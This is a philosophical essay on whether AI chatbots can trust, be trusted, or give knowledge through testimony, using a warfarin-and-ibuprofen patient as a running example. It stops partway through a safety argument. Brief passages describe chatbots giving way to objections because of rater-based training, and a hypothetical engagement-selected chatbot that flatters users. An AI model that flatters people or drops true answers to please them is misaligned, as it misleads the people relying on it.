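# Trust and trustworthiness in AI agents: whether AI can trust, be trusted, and judge who deserves trust

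## What trust, trustworthiness and testimony are

Trust is the attitude of a person (the truster) who depends on someone else (the trustee) for something and leaves it to them. Trustworthiness is the property of a trustee that makes trust in them well placed. Philosophers have studied both mainly between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most of them think that talk of trusting institutions, science or robots makes sense only if those cases share important features with trust between persons. Whether to trust machines now matters in practice, because people ask chatbots questions they used to ask a pharmacist or a friend. A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then adjust to answer and act on requests. Whether such a system can deserve or give trust depends a good deal on what trust is, which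 philosophers have not settled.

A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks her doctor whether she can take ibuprofen for knee pain. The doctor says no, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. That evening she asks a chatbot the same question and gets the same answer in almost the same words. Both answers are correct, and she would do well to follow either, but it is much less clear that her relation to the chatbot is the same as her relation to the doctor.

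### Reliance and trust

If the patient leaves the ibuprofen in the cupboard because of what she heard and read, she relies on both. The philosopher Katherine Hawley, following Richard Holton, defines relying on someone to do something as acting on the supposition that they will do it. Tallant (2017) quotes this definition in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*. It also covers objects, since a person who puts books on a shelf relies on the shelf. Reliance does not require certainty, so the patient can have doubts about the chatbot and still plan her week around its answer.

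Trust is reliance plus something else. The usual illustration of the difference comes from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which set the terms for most later work. Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier writes that if he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. People who trust someone, by contrast, can be betrayed. Baier also points out that people can still rely on others after they stop trusting them. After someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, customers may have to go on buying there, and they may count on other shoppers' fear of the new security guards to keep the food safe.

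If a doctor answered a patient's question without looking at her chart and got it wrong, the patient would have grounds for resentment as well as any harm she suffered. If the clock in the waiting room ran slow and she missed her bus, she would only be annoyed. It is not obvious which of these reactions fits a wrong answer from a chatbot.

A truster can also be betrayed without being disappointed. In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman describes a trustee who does exactly what the truster wanted, but only because somebody coerced her, and argues that she has still betrayed him. If Hinchman is right, a flawless record does not by itself prove that a trustee was trustworthy.

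Trust is usually limited to particular matters. A patient may trust her doctor about drugs but not about her boiler, so philosophers tend to describe trust as a three-place relation, "A trusts B to do X". Baier prefers "A trusts B with valued thing C" because it highlights the discretion a trustee normally has in looking after C. That discretion has limits. Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Even if she means well, she has acted in an untrustworthy way because she has taken on more than the parents entrusted to her.

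### What trust adds to reliance

Almost everyone in the debate agrees that a trustworthy person must be competent at the task and willing to do it. They disagree about whether the willingness has to be of a particular kind, and four answers matter for the arguments about AI.

For Baier, the truster relies on the other person's goodwill toward her, rather than on their habits, fear or greed, and so accepts that they could harm her but doesn't expect them to. Karen Jones added in 1996 that the truster is optimistic about the trustee's goodwill and competence, and expects the trustee to be moved by the thought of being counted on. Jones concluded that a person can trust only things with wills, but she allowed that these agents might be "natural or artificial", in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*.

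Relying on someone's goodwill seems neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting them. Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor simply for her professionalism, without expecting goodwill. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill but does not trust her. Jones at first stretched "goodwill" to include conscientiousness and similar motives, but she later worried that the word then meant nothing more than some positive motive, and she gave the theory up.

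Hawley defines trust in terms of commitments rather than motives. To trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat what he leaves, you rely on him, but you have no complaint on the day he brings less. A complaint starts to make sense if the two of you have fallen into the habit of eating together and he has told you what he plans to bring tomorrow. Commitments in Hawley's sense can be implicit, trivial, unwelcome, or simply part of a job, so a doctor has one to her patient from the moment she takes the post, and her motive for honouring it is irrelevant.

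There are counterexamples to Hawley's definition, but most of the problems they raise look fixable. Tallant imagines a shopper, Hilary, who knows that an online retailer has promised delivery by Christmas and is confident that it will deliver, but buys from a local store to support local business. Taken literally, Hawley's definition implies that Hilary distrusts the retailer, because she believes it has made a commitment but does not rely on it to keep it. This is clearly wrong. Tallant proposes that distrust requires *reservations* about whether one could rely on the other party. A case from Andrew Kirton raises a deeper problem because, if it involves trust, it is trust that people will break a commitment. An enlisted sailor, struggling in the water after his ship had sunk, trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats.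 The rescuers saved the officers first, and he felt betrayed.

Russell Hardin locates the extra factor in self-interest. The patient trusts the doctor because she thinks the doctor wants their relationship to continue and so has her own reasons to consider the patient's interests. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest. It explains trust between people who know little of each other beyond what each stands to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which an employer reliably treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He meets Hardin's condition, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Hardin therefore seems to have described a kind of reliability rather than trustworthiness.

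The fourth answer, from Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a form of trust that he thinks the others miss. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it while putting the question of its reliability out of mind. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests it before each step, and she is glum rather than shocked when it gives way. On a pavement, she doesn't think about the ground at all. Climbers trust their ropes in this way, and when they say that a failed rope betrayed them, Nguyen takes them at their word. He thinks they had made the rope part of their own functioning, so it failed them as a shaking hand or a bad memory might. He offers this as one form of trust alongside the others.

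Our patient asked the chatbot after she had asked her doctor, but on Nguyen's account she probably still trusts the doctor if this was one idle query. Nguyen treats trust as a general disposition not to question, which comes in degrees and can lapse for an evening without disappearing. A patient who looks up everything her doctor tells her relies on the doctor but no longer trusts her in this sense. Baier thought that trust may not survive the inspection of its roots, and someone who lends a car and then secretly follows it all the way home has surely stopped trusting the driver.

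What has to be going on inside the trustee depends heavily on which of these accounts one accepts:

- For Baier and for Jones in 1996, the trustee needs motives of the right kind, directed at the truster or at what the truster cares about. This is the heaviest demand.
- Hardin needs a trustee with interests of its own, which values the relationship enough to take the truster's interests on board.
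- Hawley needs no particular motive. The trustee does have to be the sort of thing that can have a commitment, and Nguyen counts this as still treating the trustee as an agent.
- Nguyen needs nothing. Ropes have no psychology.

Much of the disagreement over whether an AI can be a trustee, or a truster, goes back to this choice.

### Trust without trustworthiness, and the reverse

Trust is an attitude in one party and trustworthiness is a property of the other, so either can occur alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust *justified* when it is rational given what the truster has to go on, such as good evidence, and *well-grounded* when the trustee is in fact trustworthy. Suppose the doctor has an excellent record but has recently begun to take money from the maker of a rival painkiller. The patient has no way of knowing this and still trusts the doctor, so the patient's trust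 is justified but not well-grounded.

Failing to trust people who deserve it does as much harm as misplaced trust and gets less attention. Barimah (2024), in *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts*, discusses the philosopher Heidi Grasswick's argument about communities that experts have betrayed. In the Tuskegee study, American government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to watch the disease progress. In Nigeria, a drug company's trial of a meningitis treatment caused lasting suspicion of vaccines and clinical research. Given the evidence they have, people in such communities can reasonably distrust later researchers who deserve trust, but they may then miss the benefits of sound medicine.

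Distrust is also more than the absence of trust, since someone who has never used a chatbot may neither trust nor distrust it. For a chatbot's developers, getting people to trust it and making it trustworthy are separate jobs, because a warmer tone of voice might increase people's trust without making the chatbot more trustworthy.

### Testimony

The doctor gave the patient testimony, which here means any act of telling, spoken or written, from which a hearer can form a belief. Whether a chatbot *tells* anyone anything in the full sense is disputed, but its answer reached her in the same form. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume's view that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from what others report. Gelfert adds that most philosophers agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge. They disagree about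 how and when it gives knowledge.

Reductionists, whose view goes back to Hume, hold that the hearer needs independent reasons to believe the speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, she must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. She must also have no undefeated reason to think that what she heard is false. The view is called reductionism because it reduces the hearer's justification to perception (she heard the words), memory (such words have usually proved true) and inference, with testimony adding no new source of justification.

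A *global* reductionist asks for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Few people could collect it, because they would have to ask Bill to check Alice and Carly to check Bill, and would eventually have to rely on Alice again. Testimony in general is also a strange thing to rate, since it includes both what your friends say about their taste in music and what they say about politics. *Local* reductionists therefore ask only for reasons to believe this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. If a friend tells you he has a new puppy, you can go and look, and after a few such checks you have a record of how reliable he is on such things.

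The patient is in a worse position to check what she is told. To test her doctor's claim directly, she would have to take both drugs and see whether she bleeds. The diploma on the wall is itself testimony from a university, and a neighbour's recommendation is testimony too. Reductionists reply that a hearer can infer the best explanation of why a speaker said something, or can rely on context, since people who answer this sort of question in this sort of setting are usually right. That may be enough for the patient, but it is harder to see how it helps a three-year-old, who has had no time to gather evidence about her parents and yet seems to learn from them all day.

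Anti-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, take such cases as a sign that the condition is too strict. They hold that a hearer has a right to believe what she is told unless she has a reason to doubt it. Reid compared testimony with perception. A person may believe there is a table in front of her without first proving that her eyes are reliable. He also thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, with some sense of when not to. Some recent defenders add that the hearer must stay alert to signs that the speaker is unreliable.

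The standard objection to a default right to believe testimony is that it licenses gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook. It contains a report, in what appears to be English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder knows nothing about how aliens come to write what they write, so she has no reason to doubt the report or to believe it. Believing it seems irrational. The case is far-fetched, but it suggests that the default right draws on what we already know about human speakers. Several philosophers have settled on compromises. In one, the hearer needs only weak reasons, enough to make it not irrational to believe the speaker, provided that the speaker really is reliable.

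Defenders of the assurance view hold that a doctor who tells her patient not to take ibuprofen does more than provide evidence about the drug. She also takes responsibility for the truth of what she says and invites the patient to trust her for it. If the patient had only read the same warning in the doctor's note to a colleague, the patient would have had good evidence but no assurance from the doctor. Barimah applies this view to scientific experts. A researcher who tells, advises or reports to the public has vouched for what she asserts, and the public may blame her if she was careless, but a researcher who never addresses the public has not invited anyone's trust.

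Stephen John, whom Barimah is arguing against, thinks laypeople may defer to scientists because institutions hold scientists' claims to a standard, regardless of what any individual scientist has vouched for. On his view, the system of medical research and licensing behind the doctor supports the patient's belief, whereas Barimah thinks the doctor does.

### How a language model is made

The chatbot's answer has a different origin. A language model is a neural network, a very long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. At first these probabilities are close to random.

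Developers measure how badly a network is doing with a *cost function*, a formula that turns the network's outputs on a batch of examples into a single number, lower for better. After each batch, the training program calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that number, then shifts the parameter in the direction that lowers it. A *reward* is the same kind of measure with the sign reversed, so training raises it.

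In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the examples come from an enormous collection of human writing, and the cost at each position is

cost = −ln p(the token that actually came next).

A medical page in the collection might contain the words "warfarin with ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding". If the network gives "bleeding" a probability of 0.05, the loss on that word is about 3.0. The loss falls to 0.69 if training raises the probability to 0.5, and to 0.11 at 0.9. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If a forum post claims that the two drugs are harmless together, training with the same formula raises the probability of "harmless" after the words that precede it. The network therefore learns both truths and mistakes to the extent that people tend to write them down.

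A network that has only been pretrained may well continue a patient's question with three more questions, as a web page would. Fine-tuning corrects this by using the same loss formula to train the network on sample conversations in which a good answer follows each request. Developers usually calculate the loss only on the answer's tokens.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, has no text to copy. The model writes whole answers, and something scores them. Often the score comes from people at one remove. Raters look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one. Its own cost for each pair is

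cost = −ln σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

With scores of 2 and 1 the right way round, the cost is 0.31. The wrong way round, it is 1.31. The language model then trains against these scores, and to stop it from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, developers add a penalty:

cost = −reward + β · ln(probability of the answer now / probability before this stage).

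If β = 0.1, an answer that earns a reward of 2 but has become 148 times as likely as it was has a loss of −2 + 0.1 × 5 = −1.5, since the natural logarithm of 148 is about 5. An answer that earns a reward of only 1.8, with no change in probability, has a lower loss of −1.8.

Raters can only reward what looks right to them, and a rater who knows no pharmacology may prefer a confident wrong answer about warfarin to a hesitant right one. For some tasks, developers can replace raters with a program that checks whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests, and awards 1 or 0. Developers can also pursue two aims in one training run, as they do with the drift penalty, by writing each aim as a term, multiplying one term by a weight, and adding them. They can add a term for any other property of a model's answers that they can measure, and its weight determines how much of the original reward training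 sacrifices for that property.

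## Whether an AI can be trustworthy or only reliable

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". One of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reconstruct the argument behind remarks like his. Broadened a little to cover other versions, it runs:

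1. To be trustworthy, and not merely reliable, a trustee must have a certain feature. Depending on the philosopher, this is goodwill toward the truster, responsibility for what it does, or belief in what it says.
2. AI systems lack that feature.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy. At best they are reliable.

Sceptics about AI think that AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. It makes sense to ask whether a swindler is trustworthy, but they think asking this about an AI system is a mistake, like asking what colour a number is. On their view, a chatbot that had never made a mistake about warfarin would be no more trustworthy than an accurate clock, and one that got half its answers wrong would not be untrustworthy. In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) takes this position on AI in medicine, which he thinks doctors and patients can rely on but cannot trust.

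### Goodwill and responsibility

Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues against the expert group's guidelines. He begins with the conditions of trust that AI can meet. A passenger in a self-driving car can be confident that it will get her home, believe it competent to do so, and be vulnerable if it fails. On what Ryan calls the rational account, these conditions are enough for trust, because trust is a prediction about what the trustee will do.

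Ryan thinks the rational account of trust actually describes reliance. He uses Nancy Potter's version of the employer example, in which a man treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. Women who know his reason can predict that he will treat them well, and the rational account would have to call that trust. People also sometimes trust others despite a bad record, as when a government signs a peace treaty with a neighbour that broke the last one.

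The affective account is the goodwill view of Baier and Jones. Ryan replies that developers can program a machine to imitate emotional reactions, but nothing the machine does matters to it. The normative account requires a trustee who understands what the truster expects and can properly be blamed for letting her down. Ryan discusses this account using Tavani's story about a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light while Tavani is rushing his wife to hospital. Tavani feels let down but admits it would be unfair to call this betrayal, since the robot's software left it no choice.

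Ryan's argument is motivated by a fear that talk of trustworthy AI makes it easier for companies to deny responsibility for their machines. Some philosophers have argued that nobody controls a learning machine closely enough to answer for what it does, but Ryan thinks it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash on those grounds. That is a good reason to keep blaming carmakers, but it doesn't show that a machine could never share the blame, since people often hold both an employee and an employer responsible for the same accident. The argument therefore depends on the claim that machines neither feel nor understand, for which Ryan offers little independent support.

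Ryan also limited his argument to narrow AI, systems built for specific tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. A language model that can discuss both warfarin and tax law doesn't fit that description well. But if he is right that machines feel nothing, the number of tasks they can do makes no difference to his argument.

Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, suggests a partial reply. People make AI systems for purposes, so the systems have *derived* intentionality, meaning that their states are about things and directed at goals because their makers' thoughts are. Chen thinks this could entitle us to expect things *of* a system as well as to predict what it will do, and that, together with our growing dependence on such systems, it makes feelings of betrayal more likely when they fail. Chen concedes that dependence alone would not be enough,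 because people at the mercy of tornadoes don't resent them. But derived intentionality may not add much, since a shopping list also has it (the list is about milk because the shopper wants milk) and people don't feel betrayed by shopping lists.

### An informant who believes what she says

A chatbot that answers questions is an informant. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that a sceptic about such chatbots needs only the premise that a trustworthy informant must present information she believes to be true, which is much weaker than requiring goodwill. Someone who tries to lie to you but has the facts wrong, and so accidentally tells you the truth, has still betrayed your trust.

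Pritchard also draws support from a case that Jennifer Lackey devised for a different purpose. A creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution because it is her job, and she teaches it well. She hides from her pupils and colleagues that she believes none of it. Her lessons are accurate, and she knows that the experts agree with them. Pritchard accepts that her pupils can and should rely on her. He is not sure that she is lying, because what a teacher says in her professional role may not express her own opinion. But if a pupil gave up the creationism of a religious upbringing because of these lessons, and then learned that the teacher never believed them, Pritchard expects that the pupil would feel betrayed. He concludes that the teacher was reliable but not trustworthy.

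Pritchard considers this a minimal condition, because we usually want more from an informant. If a car salesman notices that a customer has badly misjudged a car and he keeps quiet, he has betrayed her trust even though he said nothing false. Pritchard also thinks the condition follows even from Hawley's account, because he takes an informant to be committed to the truth of what she asserts.

One can share his reaction to the teacher and still doubt the condition. Perhaps the pupil is hurt because the teacher let him think she was speaking for herself. If she had said on the first day that she would teach what biologists have established and keep her own views out of it, he would have much less to complain about, even though she would believe no more of it than before. She does keep a Hawley-style commitment to teach the curriculum accurately. If the fault is concealment, a chatbot that openly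 presents its answers as a report of what medical sources say might not need beliefs about warfarin.

Pritchard thinks that current AI cannot meet even the minimal condition. A generative system has learned from a vast number of examples to imitate human reasoning, and in his view it doesn't understand the sentences it produces. It therefore cannot believe them, or disbelieve them, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. People who take it to be sincere have fallen for what computer scientists call the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot: they credit the machine with thought because its output looks like the product of thought. He leaves open that some later kind of AI might understand what it says. (He has a separate argument that generative AI fails even as an object of reliance, because its answers, though usually right, could easily have been wrong.)

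His evidence comes largely from chatbots' mistakes. When a user points out that a chatbot has invented a source, it usually takes the claim back at once. He thinks an honestly confused person would not give in so readily, and a deceiver would stick to the story. He concludes that the chatbot was never concerned with truth, which Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". But the quick retractions might also come from training. Developers train chatbots on the approval of raters, and a system trained that way might learn to give way to an objection whatever it had represented as true. Giving way would then not show that the chatbot was indifferent to truth, just as a nervous student may withdraw a correct answer she believed because the examiner frowned.

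In Pritchard's other example, an AI system can completely misdescribe an image because of changes too small for a person to see. This suggests that the system processes images very differently from us, but whether that difference rules out belief depends on what belief is.

### Whether language models have beliefs

Pritchard describes a general consensus, with some dissent, that generative AI lacks real understanding. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, describe a significant debate across computer science, cognitive science, philosophy and economics. They start from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. They test whether such predictions work, without committing to interpretationism as a theory of belief.

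In one test, Smolin and Wilder gave a language model the details of 500 patients and had it answer sixteen different prompts about chronic kidney disease for each one. For some prompts, the model had to estimate how likely the disease was, as a number, a rating or a range. For others, it had to make a decision, such as whether to order a test, sometimes with instructions about how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm, or with the decision framed as a bet. They did the same for 500 cases from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly the werewolf, and for 500 predictions about the results of social science experiments.

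They then asked whether one hidden number per case could account for all sixteen answers. They call it z, a number between 0 and 1, and treat it as the model's degree of belief that, say, this patient has the disease. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

logit Pr(yes) = a + b · logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The constants a and b depend on the prompt, not the patient. Suppose that for one prompt a = 1.4 and b = 2. A model with a belief of 0.2 then orders the test about 20% of the time, and one with a belief of 0.5 orders it about 80% of the time. The tipping point, where both answers are equally likely, is a belief of about 0.33. If a = 7 and b = 10, the tipping point is the same, but the model almost never tests at 0.2 and almost always tests at 0.5, as if it were following a firm rule. The formula allows only a steady rise (or fall) in the chance of a yes as belief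 increases, so it cannot fit every pattern of answers.

To test the idea, the researchers estimated z for new cases from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The most capable models remained predictable even when the formula had not been fitted to the framing of the decision or to the subject. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

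Smolin and Wilder review some of the evidence against this view. Earlier studies found that models make contradictory choices when a problem is reworded, act against what they have stated, and give probabilities that break the rules of probability. For example, a model might give an event a 60% chance and then turn down a bet worth taking at any chance above 33%. Smolin and Wilder answer that people do all of this too, and that the most capable models do it much less often.

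A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything. A thermometer with Celsius and Fahrenheit scales also gives two answers that one hidden number predicts perfectly, but it believes nothing. The comparison is unfair to the models because their behaviour, unlike a thermometer's, carries over to new subjects and new kinds of decision. Still, it shows that agreement among outputs is not enough for belief.

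Lackey's teacher poses a harder problem for Pritchard's condition in particular. If someone questions her only in the classroom, her sixteen answers about evolution will be consistent, and a single probability will predict them all, but it will describe what she professes rather than what she believes. To find out what she believes, someone would have to observe her outside the classroom. Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities a capable model states are fairly good guides to the probability that predicts its other answers. This is some evidence that the model's statements and decisions agree, though both could be part of a role it is playing.

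Interpretability research, which studies a network's internal activity, is the closest equivalent for a model to following the teacher home. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to tell from that activity whether a statement is true. If a probe succeeds, the network contains information about the statement's truth. This alone doesn't establish belief, since a library contains such information too. Researchers would also need to alter the internal state and see whether the model's answers and decisions change to match. Even a clean result would probably not satisfy Pritchard, who requires understanding, but it would make his comparison with the thermometer hard to defend. It would also give researchers a reason to train models so that their output matches their internal state.

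It is also unclear whether the believer would be the underlying model or the model in a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, split the conversation into separate copies and questioned each copy. They found that a model's beliefs change meaningfully as it reasons, so the model in one conversation can hold a belief that the underlying model does not. The patient's informant may therefore be the chatbot as it is in tonight's conversation, and the chatbot may believe something else in tomorrow's.

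On present evidence, the best models have something that functions in many ways like belief, at least for yes-or-no questions under uncertainty. Pritchard's claim that they cannot credibly be described as presenting what they believe looks too strong. Still, it is quite possible that they lack the kind of belief that makes sincerity valuable in a person.

### Obligations without a psychology

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reject the premise that trustworthiness needs any such psychology. People ask whether a self-driving car or a factory robot is trustworthy, sometimes answer yes, and would not withdraw that answer on learning that the machine has no goodwill. Sceptics will call this loose talk, and Zanotti and colleagues point out that "trust" and "rely on" are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech. But Simion and Kelp also define trustworthiness at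 a task as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations to do it. The stronger the disposition, the more trustworthy one is. Whether someone counts as trustworthy outright depends on a threshold that varies with the context. A doctor's patients and her hospital's funders, for example, may care about different tasks and set different thresholds.

A machine can have obligations in this sense because it can have functions. A heart has no will, but it ought to pump blood, and one that doesn't is malfunctioning. Simion and Kelp distinguish two sources of function. A *design function* comes from what the maker intended. An *acquired function* (they call it etiological) comes from a benefit that things of this kind produced in the past, which helps explain why such things still exist. The heart has only an acquired function. A knife has both, since its maker meant it to cut and knives still exist because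 they have cut things for people.

An AI system's designed function and its acquired function can conflict. Suppose two hospitals each have an AI system for detecting cancer. The first system recognises ordinary tumours. The second does exactly what its design specifies, but the design is flawed, so it cannot recognise even the simplest tumours. If we judged the systems by design alone, they would be equally trustworthy, which is absurd. But cancer detectors as a kind exist today partly because they recognise tumours, so recognising tumours is an acquired function of both systems. The second system fails to fulfil it and is therefore less trustworthy than the first.

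This verdict requires the acquired function to override the design. Simion and Kelp argue that the most important thing for anything with a function is to do its job reliably. They say that working in the way that has proved successful ensures this, while working as designed may not. They add that when people discover a more reliable way for a device to do its job, later designs adopt it. The first argument is stronger, because designers could adopt the better method for purely commercial reasons. An entirely new kind of system also has no history that could override its design, so its first users can appeal only to the maker's intentions.

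Simion and Kelp think that Hawley's account handles such cases badly, although it doesn't require motives either. Machines don't commit themselves to anything, so a defender of Hawley would have to say that a system's design sets its commitments. On that view, the flawed detector keeps all its commitments, and so does one whose designers programmed it to crash whenever it meets an ordinary tumour. The defender might reply that a detector takes on further commitments simply by being a cancer detector, as Hawley's doctor does by taking the post. But these commitments would have to come from the design of cancer detectors in general, and only particular models and types have designs.

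They also object that, on Hawley's account, a person can be trustworthy by avoiding commitments she might not keep. A self-driving car that never agreed to take anyone anywhere would break no commitments, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

The function account separates trustworthiness from some cases of mere reliability. Kant had no obligation to keep regular habits, so his regularity did not make him trustworthy about the time. But an accurate clock does have such an obligation, in Simion and Kelp's sense, so the account oddly counts it as trustworthy even though it cannot betray anyone. A sceptic who thinks that only something capable of betrayal can be trustworthy will say that this is a good theory of what makes a machine fit to rely on, but not of trustworthiness.

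### Whose benefit fixes a chatbot's function

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that machines can have functions and that functions can generate obligations, but doubts that Simion and Kelp's account works much beyond cancer detectors. A detector's only function is to represent something accurately, which is unusual among AI systems. The function of Google DeepMind's AlphaCode, for example, is to write code that solves problems. The function of YouTube's recommender is to keep people watching, and researchers have found that this leads it to recommend conspiracy videos.

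If every acquired function counts, the recommender is trustworthy to the extent that it keeps people watching, a conclusion Carter rejects outright. If only representational functions count, the recommender rightly fails to count as trustworthy, but so do AlphaCode and most of the systems that companies are now building. Carter sees nothing in Simion and Kelp's account that would let them distinguish the recommender from AlphaCode.

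In 2023 he classed ChatGPT among the systems without a representational function, arguing that its training favoured fluent conversation over accuracy where the two conflicted. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers that a program can check, so a chatbot's training selects at least partly for accuracy. A chatbot may still stay on the market for reasons other than accuracy.

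Simion and Kelp's account offers some basis for an answer, because it makes an acquired function depend on a benefit. AlphaCode's code benefits the people who use it, and an evening of conspiracy videos arguably does not benefit the viewer. The answer then depends on whose benefit counts. Hearts pump blood for the benefit of the animals that have them, and knives cut for the benefit of their owners. For AI, Simion and Kelp refer only to "the benefit that the relevant AI brings" and don't say who receives it.

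Suppose a company runs two versions of a chatbot. One tells a patient not to take ibuprofen with warfarin, and she closes the app. The other gives her the same warning, then asks about her knee and her weekend plans, and at other times tells her what she hopes to hear. People spend longer with the second version and see more advertisements, so the company keeps it and drops the first. After several rounds of this selection, every chatbot the company offers descends from the talkative one.

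If benefit to the company counts in determining a chatbot's function, then these chatbots' function is to keep people talking, and the flattering version is the trustworthy one. The rule that an acquired function overrides the designed one makes this worse. In the cancer case, that rule protected patients from a bad design. Here, even if the designers sincerely wanted accurate answers, the rule would override that good design.

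Counting only the user's benefit avoids that result, but then it is hard to find any function. The accurate warning benefited the patient, but it does not explain why the talkative version survived, since the version that disappeared gave the same warning. Its talkativeness explains its survival but did her little good. Real cases will be more mixed, because people return to a chatbot partly for useful answers, and a lonely user may benefit from the conversation itself.

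An example that Simion and Kelp give in passing probably offers a better way out. They suggest that the human practice of telling one another things has lasted because it has given hearers knowledge, so someone who tells without knowing takes part in it defectively. A chatbot that answers a question about warfarin might inherit the obligations of that practice, however its maker makes money. The hearer would then be the beneficiary, as she is when a person tells her something. But this requires that the chatbot can really tell her something, which Pritchard doubts. The chatbot also belongs to other kinds, such as companions and advertising media, so the account must explain why its duties as an informant come first.

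### Which concept of trust to use

These disputes might never end if each side is describing a different concept of trust. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, proposes asking which concept would be best to have. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they redefined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto, because the new definition explained more.

Viehoff wants a concept of trust to distinguish trust from reliance, help explain how trust can be rational and how people manage to cooperate, and make sense of distrust and of how people feel when trust fails. He compares narrow concepts, which apply only to agents with capacities such as goodwill or commitment, with wide ones, such as Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, which also apply to objects such as ropes and phones.

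Neither the narrow nor the wide concept of trust is clearly better. The narrow one captures the fact that people, unlike ropes, may try harder because someone trusts them, while the wide one captures the point at which we stop checking and become vulnerable in a new way. Viehoff thinks betrayal favors the narrow concept less than it seems to. When a student he had trusted to attend misses an online office hour, he is slightly annoyed, and "betrayed" would be far too strong. When a violinist's bow fails in the middle of a concert, she feels something well beyond disappointment. He suggests that such cases share the sudden reversal of something the truster had taken for granted. That may stretch the idea too far, since people can be astonished by events they had not trusted anyone to prevent.

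Viehoff thinks either concept would serve if everyone used the same one and knew which it was. But people may mix the two, calling a chatbot trustworthy in the wide sense and then assuming, half-consciously, that it cares about them. This is essentially Ryan's fear. Viehoff cites survey research suggesting that people who think of AI in terms of trust are no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible. He also points out that this kind of confusion could be fixed either by teaching people not to apply the word to machines or by teaching them that the word implies less than they thought.

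Chen's most original point is about distrust. If machines are not the kind of thing people can trust, people cannot distrust them either, and someone unhappy with a machine can only decline to rely on it. Often even that is impossible, as when a judge uses an algorithm to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending and the defendant cannot opt out. Chen mentions evidence that such algorithms have been biased against marginalised groups, and considers the view that distrust should be the default wherever AI reinforces injustice. Distrust includes suspicion, a readiness to keep checking and sometimes anger, and by expressing it people show a system's makers that they expected better. A company could deflect this criticism by replying that distrusting its system is a category mistake, because people could only ever rely on it.

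A defender of the narrow concept can answer that the distrust should go to the company, just as Ryan directs trust to the people and organisations behind a system, and often it should. But a patient may believe that the people who built her hospital's chatbot did their honest best and still think that she has to check every answer it gives. Viehoff leans toward a wide concept that keeps some normative content, like one that Philip Nickel has proposed, in which people can hold a system to its purpose and direct any blame at its designers. He admits that the case for it depends on how people's thinking would change if they used the word differently, which is hard to predict. The change could also turn out badly, since one study he cites found laypeople more likely to trust an untrustworthy AI than an untrustworthy human.

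## Whether taking an AI's word can give knowledge

Suppose the patient with the sore knee never asked her doctor and has only the chatbot's answer that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. She believes the answer and it is true, but a lucky guess can also be true, so she may not *know* it. Pritchard argues that she does not, and would not even if chatbots were right nearly all the time.

### The safety argument

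The argument runs:

1. It is appropriate to rely on something for an outcome only if the outcome is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have failed to happen.
2. A high success rate does not make an outcome safe.
3. Language models are usually right but could easily give false answers.
4. So it is not appropriate to rely on a model's word alone, and models are untrustworthy even in the sense in which a rope or a car can be trustworthy.
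5. Knowledge requires safety too. A person knows something only if, forming her belief in the same way, she could not easily have ended up with a false one.
6. So a person who believes something only because a model said so does not know it.

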